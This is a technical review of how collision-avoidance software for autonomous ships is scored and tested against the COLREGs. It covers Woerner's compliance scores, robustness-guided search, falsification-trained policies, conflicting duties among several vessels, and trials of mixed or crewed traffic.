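The simplest score is the number of collisions. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, object that officers do not judge a passing that way, because a closer pass is riskier even if the ships don't collide. They also found that many papers claimed compliance with the rules without defining it. Their method scores each ship out of 100 for safety and for compliance with each rule that applied to it.

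The safety score depends mainly on the CPA. The evaluator sets a preferred distance, a minimum acceptable distance, and the distances that count as a near miss and a collision, then gives each a score. Distances in between get a score in proportion. For the worked encounter, suppose the evaluator gives 100 points for 1,000 m, 60 for 500 m, 20 for 200 m and zero for 100 m.

The score for the give-way vessel under Rule 16 starts from the safety score and shrinks with each fault. For late action, the program multiplies it by

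1 − D × (r_detect − r_manoeuvre) / r_detect

where r_detect is the distance at which the own ship detected the other vessel, r_manoeuvre is the distance at which it acted, and D is the largest deduction the evaluator allows, here 50 per cent. For a turn that other ships would hardly notice, the deduction is

50% × (30 − turn in degrees) / 30

and there is a similar one for a change of speed.

Suppose the northbound ship detects the other vessel at 4,243 m but turns 30 degrees to starboard only after 240 seconds, when the distance has fallen to 849 m. It passes the other vessel at 220 m, so the safety score is 20 + 40 × (20 / 300), or about 23. The distance fell by 80 per cent before the ship turned, so the deduction for delay is 40 per cent. The turn is large enough to avoid a further deduction, and the Rule 16 score is 0.6 × 23, or about 14.

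| Northbound ship's action | CPA | Safety score | Rule 16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 30 degrees at once | 1,100 m | 100 | 100 |
| Turns 30 degrees after 150 seconds | 550 m | 64 | 48 |
| Turns 30 degrees after 240 seconds | 220 m | 23 | 14 |
| Turns 5 degrees at once | 185 m | 17 | 5 |

None of the four runs ends in a collision, so a count of collisions would rate them as equal.

The northbound ship's starboard and port turns both give a CPA of 1,100 m, so the CPA alone does not distinguish them. Woerner and colleagues therefore also score the pose, which is the direction of each ship as seen from the other at the closest point. The pose score is low if either ship has the other near its bow. If each angle gets full marks at 80 degrees or more off the bow, the pose score is 61 per cent for the starboard turn, which passes behind the other vessel, and 16 per cent for the port turn,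 which crosses its bow. The evaluator can multiply the safety score by the pose score, or use the pose score only as a small bonus so that a sound manoeuvre loses no marks. The Rule 15 score has a separate penalty for crossing ahead.

The stand-on vessel, by contrast, loses points for changing course or speed. It loses nothing for a turn of up to 2 degrees, but the deduction then grows to 50 points at 30 degrees. Halving its speed loses it 25 points. The program must not deduct anything if the vessel was right to act because the give-way vessel had failed to. Woerner and colleagues note that admiralty courts have repeatedly found stand-on vessels partly at fault, usually for 25 per cent, when they did nothing before a collision. The tester, rather than the ship's designer, therefore has to decide when the stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course ended, which Rule 17 leaves open.

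Other settings matter just as much. The algorithm, as Woerner and colleagues print it, ignores any deduction of less than 30 per cent for an unnoticeable turn. With the default values, a turn of more than 12 degrees therefore loses no points for being hard to notice, although the same paper cites 30 degrees as common practice and 35 as a minimum from case law.

Two evaluators can also disagree about which rule applied. Woerner and colleagues' default treats a meeting as head-on if each ship is within 13 degrees of the other's bow, while Pedersen and colleagues use 5 degrees. For example, two ships of equal speed could be on a collision course, with the other vessel 8 degrees to port of the own ship's bow. If the own ship holds its course, it complies under Pedersen and colleagues' limit, which makes it the stand-on vessel. Under the 13-degree default, it has failed to turn to starboard as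 Rule 14 requires. A compliance score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester publishes the settings with it.

Woerner and colleagues made the settings adjustable so that a certifying authority could choose them. They intended the scores for a "road test" for autonomous vessels. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) likewise starts from the point that people cannot judge thousands of simulated runs by eye.

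### Robustness as a score

A tester can also score a run by its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies a temporal logic formula and negative if the run violates it. For two conditions joined by "and", the robustness is the lower of the two values. For "eventually" it is the highest value in the time window, and for "always" the lowest.

Degrees and metres cannot be compared directly, so Müller and colleagues convert every margin into seconds. Their crossing formula requires a turn of at least 20 degrees, and their simulated ship can turn by at most 0.86 degrees per second. A 30-degree turn exceeds the minimum by 10 degrees, or 11.6 seconds at the maximum turn rate. A 15-degree turn scores −5.8 seconds, and no turn scores −23 seconds. The formula also requires the ship to leave the collision course, and the score of the whole run is the smaller of the two margins.

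Robustness depends only on the worst margin, so it hides every other fault. If a ship turned too little and also passed too close, robustness reflects only one of the two mistakes, while Woerner and colleagues' score falls with each. The itemised score is therefore more useful to a designer who wants to know what to repair. Robustness is better for searching for encounters in which the ship breaks a rule, because its sign shows exactly whether the run broke the rule and its size shows whether a change to the encounter brought the ship nearer to breaking it.

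### Choosing the next simulation

*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2022) uses robustness to decide which encounter to simulate next. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that here estimates the robustness score of encounters that haven't been simulated, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar encounters produce similar scores.

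Here is a small example with invented numbers. The tester varies only the other vessel's speed, from 6 to 14 m/s, and requires a CPA of at least 500 m. The score is the CPA minus 500. A run at 6 m/s scores 500 and a run at 14 m/s scores 100. Before any run, the model expected a score of 300 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 300. The similarity between two speeds a and b is

k = exp(−(a − b)² / 8)

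so speeds 2 m/s apart have a similarity of 0.61 and speeds 4 m/s apart have one of 0.14. The two tested speeds are so far apart that their results hardly overlap, and the estimate for a new speed is very nearly

expected score = 300 + k₁ × (500 − 300) + k₂ × (100 − 300)

standard deviation = 300 × √(1 − k₁² − k₂²)

where k₁ and k₂ are its similarities to 6 and 14 m/s.

| Other vessel's speed | Expected score | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations below |
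|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s (tested) | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 8 m/s | 419 | 239 | −58 |
| 10 m/s | 300 | 294 | −289 |
| 11 m/s | 244 | 283 | −323 |
| 12 m/s | 181 | 239 | −296 |
| 14 m/s (tested) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A simple policy is to simulate the speed with the lowest value in the last column, here 11 m/s. The estimate for the midpoint, 10 m/s, is slightly more uncertain, but 11 m/s is closer to the run that nearly failed. The program then uses the new result to update its estimates across the range and chooses again. Torben and colleagues' method likewise favours encounters with a low expected score or high uncertainty. It stops when it finds a run that breaks the requirement, or when, according to the model, it is likely enough that no encounter in the range would.

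Researchers tried one testing method on the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel, with separate requirements for safe distance, completing the mission and following the rules. The method verified some behaviour in a feasible time and found failures that the researchers judged would be hard to find by hand or by trying every combination.

The stopping condition has the advantage of giving a level of confidence for a whole range of encounters instead of a list. That confidence depends on the assumption that scores change smoothly, but collision-avoidance software often changes its behavior abruptly. A planner may pass behind a vessel that approaches at 112 degrees and hold its course for one at 113. If the tested angles all lie on the same side of such a jump, the model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on the other side. A tester who knows the software's thresholds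 can add runs around them, but the tester of a commercial product may not know them.

### Training on the failures

Falsification is an automated search for situations in which a system breaks its specification. Testers normally hand the failures to engineers, but a learned policy can also train on them directly, as in Müller and colleagues' falsification-driven reinforcement learning.

In each round of training, the program creates 16 new encounters between the own ship and one other vessel. For each encounter, it uses up to 320 simulated attempts to search for movements of the other vessel that make the current policy break a give-way rule. The encounters go into a pool of 1,024, where the newest replace the oldest, and the policy trains on random draws from it. As the policy improves, the search has to find new weaknesses. Training lasts 20 million steps.

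A ship that never meets another vessel also satisfies a rule of the form "if there is a crossing, then turn", so the search program scores the two halves of the rule separately. Until an encounter arises, it moves the other vessel towards creating one. Then it looks for the movement by that vessel which gives the own ship the worst score on its duty. The program adds a large constant to the scores for non-encounters so that any encounter ranks ahead of them.

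The other vessel must also obey the rules, so that any breach is the policy's fault. It holds its course and speed in a crossing or when the own ship overtakes it. In a head-on meeting, it turns about 20 degrees to starboard and later returns to its course. It can manoeuvre freely only until a rule applies, so the search mostly finds difficult starts to an encounter.

Müller and colleagues compared this with a policy trained on random encounters, and tuned that policy's settings over 90 runs to make it as strong as possible. They trained each kind of policy ten times and tested it on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 found by the search. The last column below gives the range over three search methods, which performed almost equally.

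| Result | Trained on random encounters | Trained on falsifying encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests: complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random tests: complied, all runs counted | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random tests: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Falsifying tests: complied when a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Falsifying tests: complied, all runs counted | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |

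In the random tests, the two kinds of policy look almost the same across all runs, because most runs triggered no give-way rule. The difference appears only in the runs that did.

The gain in the falsifying tests is probably somewhat inflated, because the test encounters came from the same pools used to train the falsification-trained policies, which may have already trained on some of them. The improvement of about 11 percentage points on random encounters does not have this problem and is statistically significant.

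Fewer than half of the falsification-trained ships reached their goal in the random tests. They made larger detours, which Müller and colleagues present as a trade-off between following the rules and making progress. Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up. A run lasts 20 minutes, in which a ship at 10 m/s, the top of the normal speed range, covers 12 km. The goal can be about that far away, so a ship that made a proper detour could run out of time. Longer runs would show how much of the shortfall is due to the time limit.

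Even after this training, the policy broke the rules in about one in ten random encounters where they applied. For deployment, Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard such as action masking. They also expect searching for failures to become more useful as policies improve, because failures will turn up less often in random encounters while the effort of searching for one stays about the same.

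### What a passed test shows

If a system passes 55 randomly drawn encounters without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random encounters without a failure. This arithmetic does not apply to DNV's set, because its designers chose the situations to cover the rules, not to represent traffic. Passing it shows that the software can handle the basic types of encounter. A search that finds no failure is also limited evidence, because it covers only the quantities the tester allowed to vary.

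The simulator can be wrong. In the worked encounter, each second of delay before the northbound ship's 30-degree turn reduces the CPA by 3.7 m. If the simulated ship responds to its rudder 30 seconds faster than the real one, the test overstates the CPA by 110 m. With the distances chosen above, a pass that is safe at 550 m in simulation would be unacceptable at 440 m in reality. Sensor faults are even harder to simulate, and a simulator that gives the software every vessel's exact position does not test the tracker.

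One remedy is to use a real ship and simulate only the traffic. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel describe such a system from the German Aerospace Center. They tested the collision-avoidance function of an automatic track control system on collision courses that would have endangered the crew and vessel had the traffic been real. Using a real ship removes much of the error in simulating how it handles, but the simulated vessels still behave only as programmed.

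That last limit matters most for meetings with unfamiliar vessels. If the script keeps the northbound ship in the worked encounter on a straight line, a westbound vessel that immediately turns 30 degrees to port gets full marks for distance, although the same turn could cause a collision if the northbound ship gave way. The Rule 17 score would deduct 50 points for this turn. But it would not detect a conflict between two ships that both followed the rules, such as when a stand-on vessel lawfully slows down just as the give-way vessel turns to pass behind it.

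A test can reveal such clashes only if the other vessel reacts according to its own logic. Pedersen and colleagues' set-up allows this, because the other vessels' software can follow the rules fully, partly or not at all. In Müller and colleagues' set-up, the other vessel reacts but always follows the rules. MarineLink does not describe how the other vessels behaved in the 2026 campaign at MARIN, so we cannot tell from its account whether the system met anything like an unfamiliar vessel.

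## What should a ship do when its duties to several vessels conflict?

A ship can pass every two-vessel test and still meet a situation where obeying one rule means breaking another. In the worked encounter, the own ship is steering north at 10 m/s and, unless it gives way, will hit the westbound vessel in 300 seconds. Suppose there is also a third vessel, a container ship 300 m long, which is now 500 m to starboard of the own ship and 530 m behind it, steering north at 14 m/s.

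The container ship is overtaking, so it must keep clear, and Rule 17 requires the own ship to hold its course and speed. But Rule 15 requires the own ship to keep out of the westbound vessel's way, normally by turning to starboard. If the own ship makes the usual 30-degree turn at once, it collides with the container ship after 100 seconds, and if it turns 60 degrees, it does so in under a minute.

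### Rules for two vessels at a time

Rules 14 and 15 apply to "two power-driven vessels", and Rule 17 applies where "one of two vessels" must keep out of the way. A ship that meets several vessels has a separate duty to each, and the regulations do not rank these duties. Aviation has a similar gap. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X evaluates aircraft in pairs and combines the results by rules of thumb.

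Rule 2(b) has hardly changed since 1864, according to Professional Mariner's *General Prudential Rule*. It does not specify which rule a ship may depart from. With five minutes left, the danger is also not yet immediate, as in the shoal example, so a ship following the rule literally would wait until carrying out one of its two duties became dangerous.

A ship's departure from a duty may have to be justified in court. In *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, Bozzi (2024) reads Rule 17 as excusing a stand-on vessel only if its departure was necessary. Courts sometimes settle which of two duties prevails, as the UK Supreme Court did for the crossing and narrow channel rules in the Evergreen case, but such a ruling covers one pair of rules and comes years after the collision.

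Good seamanship can sometimes prevent the conflict. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) recommends overtaking on the other vessel's port side, because that vessel may have to turn to starboard to avoid a third. If the container ship were 500 m to port, the own ship could turn to starboard without trouble.

### How earlier planners chose

The simplest method is to deal with the most dangerous vessel first. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested such a system. The system gives each threatening vessel a risk score, which rises as the TCPA and CPA shrink and the closing speed grows. It slows to half throttle and turns to starboard for the vessel with the highest score, then reassesses at the next interval. In the three-ship example, the container ship is due to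 pass at 500 m. If the system's danger radius were smaller, the container ship would not count as a threat until the own ship had already turned towards it.

The system collided in 68 of 100 test cases with two other ships. A program trained to cause collisions steered those ships, so the figure does not estimate the system's collision rate in ordinary traffic. Sitorus and colleagues also did not test a system that considers both ships at once, so it is unclear how much handling the ships one at a time contributed to the collisions. An earlier version of the test, with only one hostile ship, found near-collisions but no collisions. This suggests that the second ship matters, though the two studies differ in other ways.

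Other planners add up penalties. Bergman and Ljungqvist track the type of encounter separately for each vessel and combine the penalties into one objective. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* also keeps a separate record for each vessel, and its simulations include a ship with head-on, give-way and stand-on duties at the same time. Adding penalties takes every vessel into account, but it lets several small breaches outweigh a large one. Suppose a planner gives 10 points for failing to give way to a crossing vessel and 6 for failing to stand on for an overtaking vessel. With one overtaking vessel, it breaks the stand-on duty. With two, that choice adds up to 12 points, so the planner stops giving way to the crossing vessel, even though nobody decided that a second overtaking vessel should have this effect.

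A third approach is to manoeuvre for whichever conflict the software detects first. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) uses it to simulate rule-following traffic for testing other planners. There were no collisions in 2,000 critical encounters between two such ships. The paper's demonstration with six ships split into three separate pairs, so it did not show what happens when one ship's duties conflict.

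The order of detection has nothing to do with the law or the danger. If the own ship in the example detected the container ship first, it would hold its course until that ship was past and clear. The container ship gains only 4 m/s, so it would be 300 m ahead after about 208 seconds. If the own ship then turned 30 degrees, it would pass only about 340 m from the westbound vessel.

Krasowski and colleagues also tested their ships against vessels that did not react. Between 2.8 and 4.1 per cent of these encounters ended in a collision, always while the simulated ship was standing on. They suggest adding an emergency mode, but think it would be difficult to design an efficient one that handles every conflict among more than two vessels.

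Patil and colleagues avoid choosing between duties by stopping the ship when the constraints conflict, but stopping may be unsafe if an overtaking vessel is close astern.

### A ranking with gaps

In October 2026, Lercher and colleagues, at MIT and the Technical University of Munich, published a method that ranks duties only where the collision regulations do. It uses a partial order, a ranking in which some items have no order between them. The method ranks avoiding a collision above both giving way and standing on, as Rule 2(b) implies, but does not rank giving way against standing on.

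For each other vessel, the software calculates three scores for a planned track:

- The collision score is zero if the ships stay apart. Otherwise it is minus the highest relative speed while they are within the collision radius, so a gentle impact scores better than a violent one.
- The give-way score is zero if the ship fulfils any duty to give way, and negative if it does not.
- The stand-on score works the same way for the duty to hold course and speed.

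The last two scores come from temporal logic formulas like those in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. No score can rise above zero, so a ship gains nothing by exceeding the margin a rule requires.

One plan is at least as good as another if, for every criterion on which it scores worse, it scores better on a higher-ranked criterion. The table compares the own ship's plans in this way, assuming that the other two vessels hold their courses.

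| Own ship's action | Collision | Duty to westbound vessel | Duty to container ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | Westbound vessel, at 14.1 m/s | Broken | Kept |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | Container ship, at 7.3 m/s | Kept | Broken |
| Slows to 5 m/s | None | Kept | Broken |
| Turns 30 degrees to port | None | Broken | Broken |

Slowing down is better than either action that ends in a collision, because avoiding collisions ranks highest. It is also better than the port turn, which breaks one more duty. The method doesn't rank the two collisions against each other, although one is at half the speed, because it doesn't favour any vessel over another.

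The table follows the wording of the convention. The formulas for the scores count only turns, so they would treat slowing as breaking the duty to the westbound vessel and keeping the duty to the container ship. The ship would still slow down, but the record of which rule it broke would be wrong.

Regulators would write the general ranking once, as a guideline, instead of writing one for every possible combination of vessels. In each encounter, the software would then identify the vessels present, calculate the scores and derive each ship's legal preferences.

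### Private goals below the law

The best action for the own ship depends on what the container ship does. The container ship is on a collision course with the westbound vessel, which lies to its starboard, so it must give way too. If both northbound ships turn 30 degrees to starboard at once, they stay about 700 m apart and both pass well behind the westbound vessel. But if the container ship waits 100 seconds, the own ship's turn ends in a collision.

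Lercher and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a game in which each ship chooses a track. A set of tracks, one for each ship, is a legal equilibrium if no ship could do better under its legal preferences by changing only its own track. In a legal equilibrium, a ship may break a rule only if it has no better lawful option given the other ships' tracks.

The method ranks a ship's own goals, such as arriving on time, below all the legal scores, so they only decide between plans that are legally equal. A manufacturer may also fill gaps in the ranking, for example by putting the duty to give way above the duty to stand on, but may not reverse an order that the law sets.

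Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can remove equilibria but not create them. If a joint plan is not a legal equilibrium, at least one ship has an option that is strictly better for it under the law. Private goals rank lower and cannot cancel that advantage, so the ship would still do better by changing its track. A summed cost does not guarantee this, because changing one weight can make a breach worthwhile.

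The same proof applies when a regulator only adds detail to the ranking. Rule 18 ranks types of vessel, and a regulator could extend it by requiring ships to meet their duties to the highest-ranked vessel first. In a test with two power-driven vessels and a fishing vessel, this requirement reduced the number of legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In each of the 42 removed, a power-driven vessel had failed to give way to the fishing vessel. The method also identifies any contradiction between a proposed priority and the existing ones.

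### Agreeing on one plan

An encounter can have many equilibria, and the ships must all choose the same one. Lercher and colleagues use a public score that adds up the collision scores of all the ships and then, for plans that tie, the give-way and stand-on scores. A fixed rule breaks any remaining ties. Finding the equilibria without making the ships reveal their private goals is difficult, and the paper offers two protocols for doing so.

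In belief play, each ship has the set of tracks the others could take. It assumes that legal compliance is their only objective, unless it has more information about them. The ship lists every joint plan that would be an equilibrium on that assumption and broadcasts the list. Suppose one ship lists plans 1, 2 and 5, another lists 2, 3 and 5, and a third lists 2, 4 and 5. Plans 2 and 5 are on all three lists, so every ship calculates the public score for both and commits to the one with the better score.

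This works because each ship lists only plans in which its own track is best for its private goals, so a plan on every list is acceptable to every ship. No true equilibrium is lost, provided that no ship credits another with a priority it does not have. If time runs out, any plans already on every list are still valid. If there are none, any plan already proposed is at least legal.

Iterated best response requires less knowledge, because the ships don't need to know one another's goals or available tracks. They draw up an initial joint plan and pass it from ship to ship, and each ship replaces its own track with its best response to the others' tracks. When a full round brings no change, the plan is an equilibrium. The process may never settle, and if it does, the equilibrium may not be the one with the best public score.

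### Three ships in a triangle

When three power-driven ships approach the same point from evenly spaced directions, each sees one vessel 30 degrees off its starboard bow and another 30 degrees off its port bow. Each must give way to the vessel to starboard and stand on for the one to port, so ship A gives way to B, B to C, and C to A. Since all three are give-way vessels, none can wait for the others to act.

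In Lercher and colleagues' version, the ships travel at 5 m/s and each can choose among 41 tracks, which makes 68,921 joint plans. Of these, 102 are legal equilibria. Adding a preference for each ship to reach its goal by a short path leaves 17 of those 102. If one ship then puts giving way above standing on, 11 remain, and if another adopts the opposite order, 6 remain.

In the plan with the best public score, all three ships turn to starboard and go round one another as if on a roundabout. Each ship gives way correctly but breaks its stand-on duty. Each had only two tracks that would have satisfied that duty, and both would have worsened its give-way score.

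The next table compares the two protocols. Each message contains one joint plan. Lercher and colleagues ran iterated best response from 1, 5, 10 and 20 starting plans. The last column multiplies the average number of messages per run by the smallest tested number of starting plans that found the best plan.

| Encounter | Belief play | Iterated best response, one run | Iterated best response, until best plan found |
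|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 159 | 11.4 | about 57 (5 runs) |
| Crossing and overtaking | 22 | 11.4 | about 114 (10 runs) |
| Four ships of different types | 124 | 17.6 | about 176 (10 runs) |
| Four-ship "gauntlet" | 271 | 16.8 | not found in 20 runs (about 336) |

A single run of iterated best response took only about three rounds, but it did not find the best plan in any of the four encounters. Repeating it until it found the best plan saved messages only in the triangle encounter. The protocol is therefore more useful when ships need a lawful plan quickly than when they need the best one.

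### Auditing broken rules

After the ships have chosen a plan, the method checks every rule that the plan breaks. A breach is "unsatisfiable" if the ship had no track that obeyed the rule. It is "forced" if the ship could have come closer to obeying only by doing worse on something ranked higher or left unranked. In seven encounters, the chosen plans contained no collisions and 13 breaches, all of them forced.

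This result was certain in advance because a ship that could have reduced a breach without such a trade-off would have had a better lawful option, and the plan would not have been an equilibrium. The audit is still useful because it identifies the conflicting duties behind each breach, which an investigator cannot learn from a summed cost.

A breach that the audit excuses as "forced" may not be the less serious of the two possible breaches. The duties to give way and to stand on are unranked, so the audit could excuse a ship for breaking either one to fulfil the other. In the encounter with four ships of different types, it excused a ship that failed to give way to a fishing vessel.

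One finding looks like an error in the formulas. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, which resembles the three-ship example, the audit recorded that the overtaking ship broke a stand-on duty to the ship it was overtaking, but an overtaking vessel has no such duty under Rule 13. The formulas probably treated the encounter as new after the ships had turned.

### Finding the ship that ignored the rules

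The same comparison can identify a ship that broke the rules unnecessarily. It checks whether the ship had a better lawful response to the tracks that the other ships followed. This requires only public information, so ships don't have to reveal their goals.

Lercher and colleagues tried this test in four cases. In each, one ship headed straight for its goal at full speed while the others responded lawfully. The test flagged that ship as breaking the rules in three cases. It was right not to flag the ship in the fourth, where the ship was the stand-on vessel for both of the others and the rules required it to go straight on.

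A ship can still gain an advantage while obeying the law. If several equilibria exist, it can commit early to its part in the one it prefers and leave the other ships to adapt. Lercher and colleagues suggest that a better public score might discourage this, but they don't settle the question.

### When one vessel is silent

The method has so far run only in simulation, with at most four ships. Each ship commits to a complete track before the encounter begins and cannot react to surprises. In the encounters for which the paper gives numbers, each ship chooses from only 4 to 90 tracks, so a breach that counts as forced might be avoidable with more options. The number of joint plans to search also grows quickly with more ships, and five ships with 41 tracks each would have about 116 million.

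For encounters with unfamiliar vessels, the most important assumption is that every ship takes part. Ships from different manufacturers may have different private goals, but they must all communicate and share the formulas, the ranking, the public score and the protocol. In iterated best response, a ship that doesn't communicate won't return the plan passed to it.

Belief play fails less obviously. Suppose one ship in the triangle sends nothing, and the other two leave out its list. Between 17 and 102 joint plans would then remain, because the silent ship has ruled none out. The two communicating ships could still pick the plan with the best public score, but the silent ship would not know which one they picked. It might follow its part of a different plan, and ships following different plans can collide even if each plan is safe when all three follow it.

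The test for rule-breaking also becomes less reliable. It needs a list of the tracks that the silent vessel could have taken, which depends on how that vessel handles. It could also wrongly classify a crew that gave way by slowing down as breaking the rules, since the formulas require a turn. Because the test needs the vessel's whole track, a ship cannot use it in time to avoid a collision. Lercher and colleagues hope to let ships replan during an encounter and learn about one another's preferences from observed behaviour, but it is hard to do this without wrongly inferring that a ship has priority.

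A ship can still use the ranking alone. It can forecast several things the silent vessel might do, rank its own options under each forecast, and choose one that avoids collision under all of them. Suppose the container ship in the example is silent. The table gives its closest point of approach to the own ship for three forecasts.

| | Container ship holds course | Container ship turns 30 degrees to starboard | Container ship slows to 7 m/s |
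|---|---|---|---|
| Own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard | 0 | 700 m | 660 m |
| Own ship slows to 5 m/s | 500 m | 730 m | 500 m |

The starboard turn is safe only if the container ship also acts. Slowing down is safe under all three forecasts, and it lets the westbound vessel pass at about 1,340 m. A heavy ship would need to start slowing early.

Turning is sometimes safer than slowing down. If the container ship were directly astern at the same 530 m and held its course, slowing to 5 m/s would cut the time before it struck the own ship from 132 to 59 seconds. A 30-degree turn to starboard would let the container ship pass about 360 m away. Either manoeuvre would breach the own ship's stand-on duty, and which one was safe would depend on the silent vessel's position.

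## What happens when vessels running different software meet?

A vessel that does not communicate may have a crew on board or run another maker's software. Most tests of collision avoidance include neither kind of vessel, because the other vessels follow a script or run a copy of the own ship's program. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) did let ships with different settings and programs react to one another in *COLREG 2*, a study for the Swedish shipping programme Lighthouse.

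### One program with different settings

Weber and colleagues ran most of their simulations with AIM (Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring), a program from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. AIM suggests manoeuvres to an officer, but the researchers let it carry out its own suggestions, a use that Wärtsilä does not yet intend. Wärtsilä has not published the algorithm. Two settings control when AIM acts. One is the safety domain, a lopsided oval around the ship that other vessels should not enter, and the other is a threshold for the time to closest point of approach (TCPA).

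Weber and colleagues first varied only the TCPA setting, using 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes in a three-ship encounter near the Danish island of Anholt. A later start should call for a larger turn, but the kind of manoeuvre AIM suggested for the give-way vessel also changed. A buoy that the program treated as a danger probably influenced its suggestions too.

The next test varied the safety domain in an open-sea crossing. A container ship at 20 knots had to give way to a chemical tanker at 14.5 knots, and both acted at a time to closest point of approach (TCPA) of 12 minutes.

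| Container ship's domain ahead | Tanker's domain ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 nm | 0.39 nm | The container ship turned, with the ships 4.8 nm apart |
| 1.0 nm | 1.0 nm | The container ship turned, with the ships 5.4 nm apart |
| 1.0 nm | 2.0 nm | Both ships turned, at 4.9 and 2.0 nm |
| 0.37 nm | 1.0 nm | The container ship turned, then the tanker, then the container ship again |

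In the last run, the container ship was due to cross half a mile ahead of the tanker. Because its domain was small, its software detected no danger at first, then its assessment fluctuated, and finally it turned the ship to starboard. The new track cut into the tanker's larger domain, so the tanker turned to starboard as well. That gave the container ship room to turn back to port, towards its route. Weber and colleagues describe the container ship as "chasing" the tanker. Either domain would have been defensible for a ship on its own.

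The tanker should have held its course, but AIM used the same safety domain for stand-on and give-way vessels. In the overtaking simulations, the overtaken vessel never kept its course and speed. With Wärtsilä's recommended settings, it turned towards the overtaking ship.

All head-on meetings ended in a lawful passing. Weber and colleagues expected this because the oval is narrower on the port side, which favours passing port to port. A maker that chose a symmetrical oval might not get the same result.

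AIM also keeps no record of how an encounter began. After each manoeuvre, it replaces the planned route with the new one and assesses the traffic afresh. In one simulation, the first ship's software found a crossing in which the ship had to give way, while the second ship's software found no conflict because its new route already avoided all other traffic. The second ship then turned at its next waypoint just as the first was manoeuvring. Both programs recalculated, and Weber and colleagues warn that such calculations could loop without producing a solution.

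### Two makers' programs in the same water

The other program, SHIPMAN from the company SEAMADE, is simpler and acts at a set distance. In a crossing, the give-way vessel steers for a point behind the other vessel, or slows down if it has no room to turn. A stand-on vessel holds its course and speed.

Weber and colleagues used three coastal scenarios, each with three ships, one of which has to give way to one vessel and stand on for the other. Human officers had already handled the same scenarios in a bridge simulator, in the project *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*. In one scenario, off the Swedish province of Halland, the researchers tried all six ways of mixing the two programs among the three ships, first with AIM's default domains and then with larger ones.

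With the default domains, the programs' tracks looked orderly and resembled those of the human officers, so programs from two makers can share a stretch of water without trouble. Other settings produced erratic tracks. The crewed ships' tracks were orderly throughout, even though officers differ in experience and in how they read the rules. Weber and colleagues leave open whether the officers understood the rules alike or were better at adapting to one another.

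They therefore conclude that the predictability of autonomous ships in traffic "may be poor". The hedge is appropriate because they judged the tracks by eye, and some of AIM's odd behaviour may come from coding errors in unfinished software. But the simulated sea was calm, with no current and almost perfect sensor data, so real conditions would be harder.

The mixed runs did not include the open-sea crossing, but the programs' settings suggest a problem could arise there. SHIPMAN starts to give way at 30 ship lengths, which for the 169-metre container ship is 2.7 nm, or about seven minutes before a collision with the tanker. If the tanker ran AIM, it would act 12 minutes before the collision. The stand-on tanker would then manoeuvre about five minutes before the container ship was due to give way, because AIM's threshold is a time and SHIPMAN's is a distance. The thresholds in Hannaford and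 colleagues' survey conflict in the same way.

### Crewed ships and autonomous ships

The best-known attempt to test an autonomous ship against human behaviour is MAXCMAS, a British project that Rolls-Royce led from 2015 to 2017. The team installed its program on one of the six bridge simulators at Warsash Maritime Academy, which trains ships' officers.

*MAXCMAS Project* (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017) describes the first 36 trials. In each, the program met one other ship, which an instructor steered from the control room, sometimes on a course or at a speed that broke the rules. The program handled the standard encounters well, but it met the criteria for rule-breaking vessels only after the team changed it to assess whether a vessel was complying, based on its past behaviour. If the vessel is not complying, the program sets aside the rules for head-on, crossing and overtaking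 encounters and takes whatever evasive path it finds.

That switch is risky if the program misclassifies an unfamiliar crew as rule-breaking, because the ship could then turn to port just as the crew completes a lawful manoeuvre.

The grading was also lenient, since a missed criterion counted as a failure only if the program missed it again in later trials. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it gives weak evidence about encounters the team had not rehearsed.

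In 2017, trials against crewed bridges were only planned. Rolls-Royce's *MAXCMAS success suggests COLREGs remain relevant for autonomous ships* (2018) then reported that the system avoided collisions effectively even when approaching crewed vessels interpreted the rules differently. Project leader Eshan Rajabally called its behaviour "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour", citing an assessment by Warsash instructors, who judged it as they would a person. Solent University, which Warsash is part of, adds that the system handled conflicting duties to several vessels and that the adapted simulator can join exercises with crewed bridges.

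These are the developers' own claims. Neither account gives the number of meetings with crewed ships, how the crews' interpretations of the rules differed, or how close the ships came to each other. *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* (2024), a book chapter on bridge-simulator trials of a collision-avoidance algorithm, is more cautious and describes the diverse ways seafarers avoid collisions as part of the main challenge in validating the software.

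People may also treat a ship differently if they believe it is autonomous. In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) showed 110 people, mostly Portuguese naval cadets and officers, six encounters on a chart. They told each participant which rule applied and what it required. The other vessel was chosen at random to be crewed, uncrewed or of unknown type. Another 33 people steered through similar encounters in a simulator.

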